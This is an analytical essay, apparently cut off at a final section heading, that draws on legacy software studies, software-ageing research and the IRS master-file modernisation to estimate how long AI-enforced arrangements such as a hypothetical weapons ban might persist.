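# Legacy software as evidence on how long AI-enforced arrangements would last

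## Why old software is used to ask how long AI enforcement would last

A legacy system is an old computer system that stays in use because it does necessary work and is hard to replace. Governments collect taxes, banks keep accounts and controllers direct aircraft with programs written decades ago, some in languages that few programmers still learn. These programs provide some of the longest records of how digital systems fare once institutions depend on them. They are therefore evidence on how long an arrangement would last if states or rulers handed the enforcement of a treaty, a ban, a constitution or a regime to AI and other digital systems. Old software might suggest that the arrangement would become almost impossible to remove, or that it would fail soon after people stopped maintaining it. AI might also make upkeep and replacement so cheap that the record is a poor guide.

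The example throughout is an imagined arrangement in which a group of states bans a class of weapon and uses AI systems to police the ban. The systems watch factories, laboratories and shipments, flag suspected breaches, and cut violators off from certain materials. The ban is the arrangement, and the software, AI models, hardware and data that police it are the enforcement system. Arms control today is a long way from this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections", but nobody has carried one out. Software already helps with nuclear inspection, however. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool, built by European Commission scientists, that screens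 surveillance video from nuclear sites. It cut the number of events that inspectors must review by hand from 700 in six months to 11, and the inspectors keep control of the outcome.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an institution run by it could pursue a fixed set of goals, such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, for at least millions of years. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The argument assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. It concerns whether this is feasible and leaves open whether anyone would do it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) extends the argument to treaties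 between countries, and says that digital minds could last indefinitely "given proper maintenance". Legacy systems show what maintenance has involved so far, although the oldest one in *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), is only 60 years old.

### The terms

Bennett (1995) informally defined legacy systems as large software systems "that we don't know how to cope with" but that are vital to the organisation. Both parts of the definition are needed, because people switch off programs nobody needs and replace those that are easy to replace.

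Most of the money spent on a system goes to upkeep, the continuing work of repairing, securing, powering and adapting it. According to GAO, the US government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and agencies have typically reported that about 80% of it goes to running and maintaining existing systems.

Technical debt is the extra future work that quick or outdated design choices create. The programmer Ward Cunningham proposed the term in 1992, as *Managing Technical Debt* recounts, by analogy with a loan. *Technical Debt* (2019) gives the example of a new feature that would take four days to add to a well-ordered program but takes six in a muddled one. The two extra days are the interest. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management (TDM Guide for Practitioners)* (2026) says the debt is a problem only for those who plan to change the part of the system it affects. The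 software behind the weapons ban would have to change as weapons and the ways of hiding them change, so its technical debt would matter.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has lasted until now. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives a system an even chance of surviving about 69 years. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the hazard would have to average no more than about 0.00007% a year. The hazard can also change with age. A program that has run for fifty years is more likely than a new one to last another ten if the hazard falls with age, and less likely if it rises.

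Something becomes entrenched when it gets harder to change because other things have come to depend on it, as can happen to a payroll program. An important feature of society is locked in when it has become very unlikely to change for a very long time, though writers disagree over the exact definition. For the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Forethought objects that this depends on whose abilities one counts, and instead defines lock-in as a sharp drop in uncertainty, after which only a few of the many long-run outcomes that were possible still have a real chance. If the member states could repeal the weapons ban on any day but almost certainly never would, the ban would be locked in by Forethought's definition but not by Ord's.

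### Four things that can last separately

The question of how long the weapons ban would last covers at least four things, each of which can end while the others continue: the code that runs on the enforcement machines, the service it provides (detecting breaches), the rule it enforces, and the power to change that rule.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has replaced its software while keeping its safeguards system in place. Abazi and Coyne (2018) report in *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)* that its safeguards department moved off 20-year-old mainframe technology. According to IAEA (2018), the project took three years and €41 million, and its 150 in-house staff developed more than 20 applications. Inspections continued throughout, in 182 states in 2017, and the new computers did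 not change any state's commitments. Using the lifespan of the mainframe technology to estimate how long nuclear safeguards would last would have given far too low a figure.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and treat old code as proof of an old rule. Two US Treasury systems on GAO's list are 59 and 51 years old, but Congress has changed the tax law many times since they were built. A rule can also last for decades without a service to enforce it, as the Biological Weapons Convention has.

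The parties to an ordinary treaty keep the power to amend it or withdraw. An AI enforcement system could leave them that power, or its designers could instruct it to treat any attempt at amendment as a breach. Forethought allows for institutions that are stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as a democratic vote. A ban of that kind could be very durable and still be open to repeal. Legacy systems offer little evidence about arrangements that take away the power to change the rule, since the owner of a tax or banking system normally keeps the right to switch it off.

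### Inertia and decay

A system is hard to change first of all because other programs, offices and firms build their routines around it, so they would have to change too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), citing the political scientist Paul Pierson, attributes the lock-in of sociotechnical systems less to technical superiority than to coordination, sunk costs, organisational routines and small accidents of history.

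Knowledge of why the software works as it does also gets lost. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that the understanding needed to extend a program resides in the people who developed it, and that code and documents cannot fully convey it. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. After an accident, somebody adds a safeguard that makes a service retry failed transactions, but nobody documents it or writes a test for it. Years later, a replacement written from the surviving documents leaves the safeguard out and passes every test. People who suspect that their system has many such safeguards have good reason to leave it alone. If they try to replace it and fail, they waste the money and, as GAO warns, prolong the life of the old system. Thirty years into the weapons ban, there might be nobody left who remembers why the software stops one kind of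 shipment and ignores another, and nobody would want to turn it off to find out.

Software often decays because its surroundings change, even though stored code does not wear out. The first law of software evolution, which M. M. Lehman published in 1980 and Treude quotes, holds that a program in use must keep changing or become progressively less useful, until people judge it cheaper to recreate it. David Parnas, another software engineer, identified two causes of decay in 1994: owners neglect to adapt the program to new needs, and people who do not understand the original design make changes to it. The eleven systems that GAO judged most in need of modernisation show several symptoms of decay: eight use outdated languages, four have unsupported hardware or software, and seven run with known security weaknesses. In the case of the ban, enforcement could fail with its code intact if the maker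 of a sensor went out of business, or if a new way of producing the weapon left no trace that the AI models had learned to recognise.

Inertia and decay point to opposite forecasts, but they share causes. When the last expert on a system retires, the system becomes harder to replace, so people are less likely to remove it deliberately, but it also becomes harder to keep working, so it is more likely to break.

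### When replacement pays

Inertia can keep an old system in place even where everybody would prefer a new one, as some arithmetic shows. Let *m* be the yearly upkeep of the old system and *n* that of the new one. Let *r* be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which people mark down future money against present money, so that paying *m* every year forever is equivalent to paying *m/r* today. The replacement project costs *C*. It fails with probability *p*, in which case it causes a loss *L* and the old system stays in place.

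Keeping the old system costs *m/r*. Attempting to replace it costs, on average,

C + pL + p(m/r) + (1 − p)(n/r)

because the owner pays for the project either way, and afterwards pays the old upkeep if it failed and the new upkeep if it succeeded. The attempt is worth making when this sum is smaller than *m/r*, which rearranges to

(1 − p)(m − n)/r > C + pL

On the left is the expected saving in upkeep, and on the right the cost of the project plus the expected damage.

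Suppose, as an invented example, that an old system costs $30 million a year and a new one would cost $10 million. The replacement project costs $250 million and has a 40% chance of failure, which would cost another $500 million. At a 5% discount rate, the expected gain in millions of dollars is 0.6 × 20 / 0.05 = 240 and the expected cost is 250 + 0.4 × 500 = 450, so the owner should keep the old system. If success were certain, the gain would be $400 million against a cost of $250 million, and the owner should replace it. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 17%.

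Real projects give owners reason to be cautious about *C* and *L*. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, which cost $56.5 billion in total. Many went slightly over budget, but the overruns followed a power law, in which extreme cases are far more common than on a bell curve. A budget based on the typical project therefore understates the risk. The likely mechanism, which the team reproduced in a computer simulation, is that a problem in one component causes problems in the components that depend on it. If so, dependence makes an attempt more dangerous as well as discouraging people from making one. As for *L*, the retailer Kmart and the British firm Auto Windscreens went bankrupt partly because they could not manage large IT projects. Because the study includes only completed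 projects, it is better evidence on *C* than on *p*.

Gode, Barua and Mukhopadhyay had modelled the choice much earlier, in *On the Economics of the Software Replacement Problem* (1990). In their model, each change tangles a program further and makes later changes more expensive, and a rewrite clears the tangle. For a program of 30,000 lines and a planning period of 15 years, they calculated that the best time to rewrite was after about seven years, sooner than they would expect to see in practice. The model also implied that large systems should be replaced earlier than small ones, whereas organisations commonly keep the large ones longer. The model left out the chance of failure and assumed a manager indifferent to risk, and Gode and colleagues thought that real managers' caution might explain the delay. They argued that keeping an old system need not be irrational, and conjectured that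 a manager who both dislikes risk and plans only a short way ahead might never replace it. The invented example supports their point about short planning. Ten years of savings are worth only about 154 million today, so a manager who looks no further ahead would refuse to spend 250 million even on a project that could not fail.

The rule also leaves out the time it takes to write a new system, during which the owner must maintain the old one, as Chan and Chung point out. The rule further assumes that somebody keeps paying for upkeep. An owner who no longer values the service can switch the system off without replacing it, and one who runs out of money may have to let it fail.

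Still, it explains how a system can survive without being good or wanted. In the example, the new system would do the same work for a third of the yearly cost and the owner would prefer it, but the old one stays because switching is too expensive and risky. For the weapons ban, *L* would include the months in which monitoring might fail and a state might build the weapon unseen. That loss could be large enough to keep almost any working enforcement system in place, even one that catches few violators or that the member states would never choose again. Whether the ban also stayed fixed would depend on the system's design. Officials may be able to change the rule without touching the code, but if the rule is buried in the code, it is hard to change because the code is hard to replace.

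Any of these quantities can change. Coding agents, AI systems that write and modify software, mainly reduce the cost of writing a replacement, which is only part of *C*. Treude notes that checking the new system, connecting it to others and moving the data across do not necessarily get cheaper. With the other figures in the example unchanged, replacement would become worthwhile once the old system's upkeep passed 47.5 million a year, so the system's lifespan depends heavily on whether upkeep rises with age, and how fast. Chan, Chung and Ho, in *An Economic Model to Estimate Software Rewriting and Replacement Times*, assume that it does rise.

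## Whether software ages: the Hanson–Lemire dispute and the measurements

Whether upkeep rises with age is an empirical question, though an economic model can assume that it does. Stored code does not wear out, so any extra work needed to maintain an old program must come from changes in the world around it or changes people have made to it. Software ageing is the loss of usefulness or adaptability that results from either kind of change. Under the weapons ban, it would largely determine how much work the member states had to do each year to keep detection from getting worse.

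### Lehman's laws and Parnas's two causes

Lehman's first law is that a program in use must keep changing or become less useful. It grew out of the history of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's mainframe computers of the 1960s. *A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976) attributes the pressure for change to new machines, applications and business opportunities, and to the constant need to repair faults. *The Past, Present, and Future of Software Evolution* (Godfrey and German, 2008) summarises the eight laws that Lehman eventually formulated.

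Two of the eight laws matter most to the argument about ageing. Under the first, the law of continuing change, a program becomes less useful if its owner leaves it alone. Under the law of increasing complexity, a system grows more complex unless somebody works specifically to reduce the complexity, so each change makes the next one harder unless the owner also pays for tidying that adds no new function. The remaining laws include the claims that programs keep growing, that users see quality fall unless the owners look after the design, and that the average amount of work in each release stays about the same.

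Lehman meant his laws to apply to systems that solve a real-world problem for human users. Software that only implements a fixed standard may not face the same pressure to change. The software behind a weapons ban would face it, because anyone trying to evade the ban would work to change the problem the software had to solve.

*Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) gives two causes of decay, which correspond to the two sides of this bind. One is the owners' failure to adapt a program, which Parnas calls "lack of movement". He recalls his first product, written in 1960, which would still do its job perfectly if anyone could find the right Bendix computer to run it on. Nobody would want to use it now, because users have come to expect more, so it has aged even though nobody changed it.

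The other cause is "ignorant surgery", changes made by people who do not know the designer's simple concept for the program. A maintainer who knows that concept can tell which parts of the program a change should affect. Changes made without knowing it will violate it, and whoever comes next must learn both the original rules and the exceptions. After many such changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program. People who make such changes also tend to leave the documents out of date, which misleads the next maintainer. Parnas had heard of products with more than 2,000 known, unrepaired bugs. He also mentions early systems in which each repair introduced, on average, more than one new error, so the owners had to either stop repairing the product or abandon it.

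Designers can slow ageing by limiting how much code depends on the things most likely to change, writing down their decisions, and having others review the design. Parnas nevertheless thought ageing inevitable, because designing for change depends on predicting which changes will come.

Leaving a program unchanged can also break it outright. The computer scientist John Regehr describes how improvements to a compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, can expose dormant faults in code that nobody has edited. Code that seemed secure can turn out not to be once people understand a new class of attack. Monitoring software that nobody had touched in twenty years could become easy to deceive in this way.

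### Hanson's hypothesis and Lemire's counterexamples

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, takes a broader view. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson hypothesizes that adapting a system to its surroundings tends to make it more fragile and "harder to readapt to new contexts". Hanson sees this tendency in human and animal brains, species, single cells and product design as well as software, and has also raised it as an objection to the idea that an AI could preserve its values for ever. Parnas's account leaves more room for remedies, because training and documents can slow the damage if the worst of it comes from people who do not understand the design. Under Hanson's hypothesis, a program would lose flexibility through repeated adaptation even if skilled people did the work.

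The computer scientist Daniel Lemire argued against the hypothesis in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (July 2015). He restated it as a law that any software system, including an advanced intelligence, must become less flexible and more fragile over time. If that were true, an AI might have to limit how much it learned in order to last.

Lemire's counterexamples are among the most heavily modified programs in the world. Linus Torvalds wrote the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, for personal computers with Intel's 386 processor. By 2015, over 14,000 programmers had expanded it to more than 20 million lines, and it ran much of the internet and was the basis for Android phones. The name of Apache, a widely used web server, is a pun on "a patched server". Java programmers were still using an interface that dated from 1998 or earlier, and Lemire thought repeated updates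 had made it more flexible. He also argued that if old software became less flexible with every change, each new company would have to write its own database and web server. Instead, new companies start cheaply by building on existing ones.

Lemire's explanation was modularity, the division of a program into parts with separate jobs. When a phone makes no sound, the fault is probably in a sound driver of a few thousand lines, which a programmer can repair without understanding the millions of other lines. Lemire also argued that if Hanson were right, it should be possible to measure "software age", the damage that programmers do by working on a program, and there should be a limit to how many modifications a program can take. The Linux kernel, which people change constantly, should also be aging faster than programs that people rarely change, but Lemire believed the opposite.

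Andre Vellino, a reader of Lemire's post, reported that Nortel's telephone switching software had become more brittle as it grew, because almost everything in it depended on everything else and programmers copied features that they only partly understood. Another reader argued that Linux had become harder to change in one respect, because anyone who alters an internal interface must now deal with hundreds of device drivers and thousands of programmers who expect the old one. Lemire replied that keeping old interfaces is a choice, and that a company can decide to break them, as Apple does. That is true, but breaking an interface causes more disruption the more entrenched it has become. Lemire also granted that very little of the original Linux code probably survives, but denied that this mattered, since "change itself is not aging".

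Hanson replied almost a year after the post by distinguishing content from architecture. Content is whatever people can easily add or change without changing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else, although Hanson allows that there is a spectrum. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture becomes to change. On this view, Linux and Apache have lasted because their architectures suited problems that stayed stable, so programmers could keep adding content and few people found it worth starting a rival. When a new environment needs a different architecture, people mostly have to start again. Both writers cite Oracle's database, which some companies were replacing because it was not designed to run on thousands of servers in a cloud. Lemire stressed that Oracle had not got any worse, and Hanson answered that its architecture no longer matched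 the problem well enough.

On this reading, the two disagree less about Linux than about what to call it. Both can accept that it has gained functions for decades and that parts of its core are difficult to alter. But the reply makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If architecture just means the part that is hard to change, it is hard to change by definition, and Hanson can explain any long-lived program afterwards as one whose architecture happened to fit. In the podcast *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), Hanson still argued that large codebases inevitably rot. The host's write-up, Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, raises the tactic of replacing an old system piece by piece until none of it remains. Hanson conceded that this works but thought it only delays the end.

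The distinction still helps in thinking about the weapons ban. Suppose its designers had assumed that only large factories could make the weapon. Adding a new type of factory sensor would be a change of content. But if someone found a way to make the weapon in a small laboratory, the whole scheme of where to look and what to compare might have to be discarded, along with everything that people had adapted to it over the years.

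### Fifteen years of a telephone switch

Fourteen years before the post appeared, a team from Bell Laboratories and three other research institutions had attempted the kind of measurement Lemire asked for. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) used the complete change records of the software in a telephone switching system, which covered more than fifteen years, about 100 million lines of source code and over 10,000 developers. The team defined code as decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of the change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. The definition includes "than it should be" because some tasks are difficult in any program.

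The statistics come from one subsystem of about 2,500 files. The team first looked at how many files each change touched. In a well-organised program most changes stay in one place, so a change that touches several files suggests that the divisions between parts are failing. The share of changes touching more than one file fell to a low of under 2% in 1989, as initial development ended, then rose to over 5% in 1996.

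Next the team mapped which modules (directories of related files) programmers tended to change together. At the end of 1988 the map showed two separate clusters, one of 11 modules and one of 26. Within a year they had mostly merged, and by 1996 they were indistinguishable. The designers had meant parts of the program to be independent, but new functions they had not foreseen may have destroyed that independence. In one of the paper's examples of how this happens, which Hanson might have used himself, many of the system's original abstractions assumed that a subscriber's telephone stays in a fixed place, and then customers began to carry wireless phones from one area to another.

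The results on faults give less support to the idea that damage accumulates steadily. Large, recent changes best predicted where faults would appear, and a module's size and complexity added nothing once the model included its history of changes. Changes do cause faults, but in the best-fitting model the contribution of each change shrinks by about half every year. In a simpler model, code a year older than otherwise similar code had only about two-thirds as many faults. Old code that people had left alone was comparatively reliable. Features whose changes touched more files tended to take more effort, but Eick and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because they had effort data on only 54 features.

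The team acknowledges that some of the wider spread of changes may reflect the growth of the subsystem. Even in 1996, about 95% of changes touched a single file. The team found no "dramatic, widespread decay", and programmers could still add new features to the product. The changes that caused the decay had also made the system more valuable, so an owner could reasonably have accepted the decay. Still, this is direct evidence that Hanson's effect exists in at least one large system, where changes that would once have stayed local came to spread. The figures don't give a general rate of ageing, because they describe one subsystem of one successful product.

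### Lehman's laws in 705 releases

*Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) reports a broader test on open-source software. The researchers collected 705 official releases of nine programs with a combined history of 108 years, including the Samba file server, the SQLite database and the Sendmail email server. For each of Lehman's eight laws, they chose one or more measurements and tested statistically whether they behaved as the law requires.

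Only the laws of continuing change and continuing growth held for all nine programs. Samba's main program, for example, grew from about 5,500 lines to more than a million in 15 years. The result on continuing change is weaker than it sounds, though. Under that law, a program becomes less useful if its owners stop adapting it. The team tested whether the number of changes was above zero, in programs it had selected partly because people were actively maintaining them. Testing the law would require programs whose owners had stopped adapting them, and the sample excludes those.

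Whether the programs fit the law of increasing complexity depended on the measure used. One measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a program. Its total rose in all nine programs, as expected, since all nine grew. After the team adjusted for the number of possible links between modules, it rose in only three. A second measure, common coupling, tracks how far modules depend on the same shared data. Its total also rose in all nine programs, but after the adjustment it rose in only one. The totals are the better guide if the difficulty of a change depends on how much a maintainer has to understand, while the adjusted figures are better if a maintainer can work on one module and ignore the rest, as Lemire supposes. Neamtiu and colleagues conclude that the law needs a more precise definition before anyone can confirm or reject it.

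The law of declining quality failed on every measure of defects. The number of known defects did not rise over time in any program, and the number per line of code fell in all of them. Defect counts are an imperfect proxy for quality, because they also depend on how many people use a program and report problems. But more users would tend to raise the count, so growth in users is unlikely to explain the result.

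These findings support Lemire's claim that people can work on a program for a decade or two without ruining it. Two details fit Hanson's account better. Programmers changed interfaces, the parts of a function that other code relies on, about ten times less often than they changed the code behind them. The team also reports, from related work, that programmers rarely set out to simplify code. Complexity mostly fell as a by-product of large restructurings. The service that BIND provides, translating internet names into addresses for much of the network, has lasted for decades in part because people discarded much of the program's code. BIND dates back to the early 1980s, but the version in the study is a major rewrite first released in 2000. In one later release, the developers completely rewrote two components, and the program shrank from 254,000 lines to 206,000.

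These samples are also biased toward software that survived. Eick and colleagues studied a product that was still selling, Neamtiu and colleagues studied programs with recent releases, and Lemire named the most successful open-source projects. If owners abandoned some programs because the code had become impossible to change, those programs would be missing from all three samples.

### How long a line of code lasts

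Another way to look for ageing is to treat a program as a population of lines and measure how the risk of change varies with a line's age. Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia (2021), in *Software evolution*, did this for 89 open-source projects that each had at least ten years of history and changes in at least 85% of its weeks. They tracked the appearance of 290 million lines and the disappearance of 207 million, counting a line as gone when a programmer deleted it or changed anything other than its spacing. In the typical project, about 30% of the lines remained at the end of the records, so the team used a standard method from medical statistics that includes surviving lines for as long as they were observed.

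The team distinguished three possible patterns in how a line of code's risk of replacement changes with age. With high infant mortality, programmers mostly revise new lines, and lines that survive the early period are fairly safe. With senescence, lines become outdated and their risk grows. In the third pattern, the risk does not depend on age. Software ageing in the everyday sense would suggest senescence.

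The team found infant mortality. Half of a typical project's lines had died by the age of 2.37 years, and the middle half of the projects had medians between 1.54 and 4.25 years. To see how the risk changed with age, the team fitted a Weibull distribution, a formula that engineers often use for the failure of components:

S(t) = exp(−λt^α)

h(t) = αλt^(α−1)

Here *S(t)* is the share of lines that survive beyond *t* years, and *h(t)* is the hazard rate at age *t*. The parameter *λ* sets the time scale, and the shape parameter *α* determines how the hazard changes with age. The hazard is constant if *α* equals 1, rises if *α* is above 1, and falls if *α* is below 1. For lines, *α* was below 1 in all 89 projects, with a median of 0.52.

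A worked example shows how strong the effect is. Take a shape of 0.52 and a median life of 2.37 years. Half the lines must survive beyond 2.37 years, so

λ = ln 2 / 2.37^0.52 = 0.693 / 1.566 ≈ 0.443

The hazard at age one is then 0.52 × 0.443, or about 0.23 a year. At age ten it is 0.23 × 10^(−0.48), or about 0.08 a year. A new line has a 23% chance of lasting ten years, because exp(−0.443 × 10^0.52) is 0.231, and a 12.2% chance of lasting twenty. A line that has already lasted ten years therefore has a 0.122 / 0.231, or 53%, chance of lasting ten more. With a constant hazard and the same median life, a new line and a ten-year-old one would each have only about a 5% chance of lasting another ten years.

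Combining the median shape and the median lifetime is only illustrative, because each is a median across projects and no single project need have both. Even with a falling hazard, a new line of code would have only about a one in ten million chance of lasting a thousand years, if the curve held far beyond the few decades of data behind it.

Spinellis and colleagues offer two explanations for why old lines are less likely to be removed. Old lines may have proved their worth, since programmers have tested them and removed the faults. Or they may have acquired a "don't touch" status, where nobody dares to change something that works. Two patterns support the second explanation. The people who removed old lines tended to have been with the project for a long time, and in 81 of the 89 projects, lines that their own author removed had a shorter median life than lines that someone else removed.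 But turnover among programmers can also explain both patterns, because a programmer who leaves after two years can never remove a five-year-old line of their own, whether or not colleagues are afraid to change it. The study also mentions that more code may come to depend on a line as it ages, which would make an old line both valuable and risky to change.

We cannot tell from the data whether old lines of code survive because they are right or because people are afraid to change them. A falling hazard is a sign of health in the first case but of entrenchment in the second, and an owner will find out how bad the entrenchment is only when changes in the software's environment force changes to the code.

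### When a line counts as gone

The figure of 2.37 years also depends on what counts as the death of a line of code. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026), an independent researcher, studied 32.5 million new lines in 120 projects written in TypeScript, a language used mainly for web software. Researchers have begun to use the lifetimes of lines to judge code written by AI agents. Gurov identified ten errors that can distort measurements of these lifetimes, and had made six of them in earlier versions of the work.

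One common practice is to count a line as dead when it no longer appears in the next version of its file. Every line affected by moving a function to another file or renaming a variable then counts as dead, although nothing has left the program. Gurov wrote software to match each deleted line with any new line that resembled it closely enough, and found that 8.3 million deleted lines had been moved or rewritten. Counting those as deaths would have added about three false deaths for every four real ones. The median life of a line was 1.3 years when moved and rewritten lines counted as dead, and 3.0 years when Gurov followed lines through those changes. A second set of 167 TypeScript projects showed a similar gap, with medians of 430 and 1,018 days.

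The longer figure is probably somewhat too long. Hand checks suggested that the matching misses about one in four deaths, though it almost never records a false one. More importantly, code has at least two lifespans, one for the exact wording of a line and another for the line as people revise it. Spinellis and colleagues counted any edit to a line's text as its death, so their figure mostly measures the first.

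Gurov also found that most lines were removed along with many others. Of 11.0 million line deaths, 45% happened when a programmer removed a whole file, and another 19% in changes that deleted more than a hundred lines of a file at once. Most deaths, then, resulted from a decision about a feature or a module rather than about the individual line. Gurov's statistical models could barely predict which lines within a project would be removed this way, but they did moderately well at predicting which lines programmers would revise in small local edits. A falling hazard for lines may therefore reflect which parts of a program people decide to keep more than it reflects the lines themselves.

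Projects also differ in their underlying rate of removal. Gurov found that the rate at the 90th percentile was 12.5 times the rate at the 10th. When such projects are pooled, the average hazard can fall with age even if no line becomes less likely to be removed. For example, if two projects start with the same number of lines, and the hazard is always 1.0 a year in the first and 0.08 in the second, the average hazard starts at 0.54. After three years, 5% of the lines survive in the first project and 79% in the second, so the average hazard of the surviving lines has dropped to about 0.13. After ten years it is almost exactly 0.08, because practically every surviving line belongs to the second project.

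This limits what the worked example can show, because the example describes an average project that may not exist. It does not undermine the main result of Spinellis and colleagues, who fitted a separate curve to each project and found a falling hazard every time. But the same mixing could occur within a project that has a stable core and an outer layer that programmers constantly rewrite. The lines in the core would then have been safe from the beginning, rather than becoming safer with age.

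### From lines to systems and rules

The measurements do not support extending the falling hazard from lines of code to whole systems, or concluding that a tax program that has run for fifty years will run for another fifty. Every project in the study by Spinellis and colleagues was active throughout at least ten years of history, so the data contain millions of dead lines but almost no dead projects. When an owner switches a system off, all its lines stop running on the same day, however safe each had seemed.

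The two hazards can move in opposite directions. Godfrey and German describe a model by Keith Bennett and Václav Rajlich in which a typical system passes through four stages. The first is initial development, and the second is active evolution, when people who know the system well can still make large changes. In the third, knowledge fades and changes become costly and unpredictable, so the owners do little more than keep the system running. In the fourth, they phase it out. Programmers touch fewer lines in the third stage, so someone who measured only the lines would see the code becoming more durable as the system approached its end. Old US government systems with few remaining experts look much like systems in this third stage.

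A system can also outlast its code. If Lemire is right about Linux, almost none of its original code remains, yet the kernel runs on more machines than ever. The member states of the weapons ban could likewise keep detection running for a century, even if no line of the enforcement system's code were more than a few decades old. That would depend on their willingness to keep paying for people or AI systems to rewrite the code, which a curve fitted to how long lines of code survive doesn't measure.

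The link is even weaker for rules, because the size of a change to the code has little to do with the size of its effect. Suppose one line of the enforcement software blocks any shipment of more than 5 kilograms of a certain material. Programmers could rewrite that line ten times, in three languages, without changing the limit. Someone could also make the rule nearly useless by changing the 5 to 500. The method of Spinellis and colleagues would count both kinds of edit as the death of the line. Gurov's matching would probably treat the change to 500 as a minor edit to a surviving line, since the old and new versions look almost the same. These methods aren't wrong for their purposes, but they don't measure how long a rule stays in force.

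The falling hazard does support a narrower expectation about rules buried in code. Programmers who actively maintain a system are likely to revise recent additions within a few years and to leave alone code that has already gone unrevised for ten. If the limit of 5 kilograms existed only as a number in an old part of the program, it might stay at 5 long after the reasons for it had disappeared, especially if nobody was sure what else depended on it. But the owners of all these projects could edit any line at any time, so old lines survived because of habit, satisfaction or fear, not because the owners lacked the power to change them.

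## US federal tax and benefit systems from the 1960s and 1970s

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a system that dates from the 1960s. Congress keeps changing the tax law, and IRS programmers update the system's code to match. The agency has spent decades trying to replace the system. Its history is therefore evidence of how long some code, a service and a set of rules have each lasted.

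### How the Individual Master File works

The master file is a series of batch runs, programs that each process a large set of transactions together. An IRS privacy assessment (2024) describes early runs that prepare incoming returns for posting, followed by two central runs, numbers 12 and 15, that post each transaction to the taxpayer's account, settle the account, and determine whether the taxpayer should get a refund or a notice. The results go to other systems, and staff do not log in to the master file itself. Each taxpayer has one account, divided into modules for different tax periods, and the old programs can handle only one account and one module at a time. They are written in COBOL, a business language introduced in 1959, and in assembly language, in which a programmer spells out individual machine instructions.

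This design suited the computers of the time. They kept large files on magnetic tape, so looking up a single account meant winding past all the accounts before it. It was much quicker to save up the changes, sort them into the same order as the accounts, and apply them all in one pass. Memory was also scarce, which favoured assembly language and programs that dealt with one account at a time.

The IRS has since replaced its tape-era machines, and it describes its current tax-processing hardware as state of the art in *Modernizing tax processing systems*. In *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, Walsh (2023) reported that about 33% of IRS applications counted as legacy, but only 8% of its hardware. The IRS still processes work in the order that tape required, because its programs were written for that order and other systems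 were built around their output. According to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), virtually all IRS applications and processes depend on that output, directly or indirectly.

### The attempts to replace it

In the 1990s the IRS gave up on its broad Tax Systems Modernization programme after spending several billion dollars. Its next attempt was a new system, the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), which was supposed to take over taxpayers' accounts in groups, beginning with the simplest returns. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, the IRS abandoned that plan in 2009, when the master file still handled most accounts.

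Its successor, CADE 2, began the same year. The IRS would instead keep the master file running and replace it in stages. The first stage copied the data into a modern database and shortened the processing cycle from a week to a day. The second was to rewrite core functions in Java, a widely used modern language. The IRS planned to complete this second stage in 2014, but GAO found in 2021 that the date had slipped by nine years. By September 2024, the agency had spent $2 billion on modernising the master file.

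The central part of the rewrite covered runs 12 and 15, which contain about 200,000 lines of assembly code, according to Federal News Network. That is small compared with the programs in the studies of software ageing. The IRS had also patented a method for converting such code to Java, devised by one of its former managers, Jian Wang. Even so, the project started in April 2016 and the new engine did not go into production until the middle of 2025.

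Much of the difficulty was in showing that the new code did the same thing as the old. TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, describes how staff ran both versions on the same data and compared the outputs, which had to match. They sorted the mismatches into errors in the Java, problems in the old system's logic or data, and differences they could accept after checking the effects on other systems. The new engine was also too slow at first, taking 4.6 hours for a job that had to finish in three. It met the target only after the team doubled the number of mainframe partitions it ran on.

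The IRS planned to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before running the two systems side by side. When the team saw that it would miss this target, the chief information officer let the parallel run start anyway while repairs continued. TIGTA warned that the engine would not face a peak filing season until after it had gone live, and that the IRS would have to keep maintaining the old programs as a fallback. Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024) reported that the agency had postponed the switch until after the 2025 season. The caution was reasonable, because the IRS collects more than $4.9 trillion a year and a failed January launch would have disrupted refunds at the start of filing season.

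### A new engine in an old system

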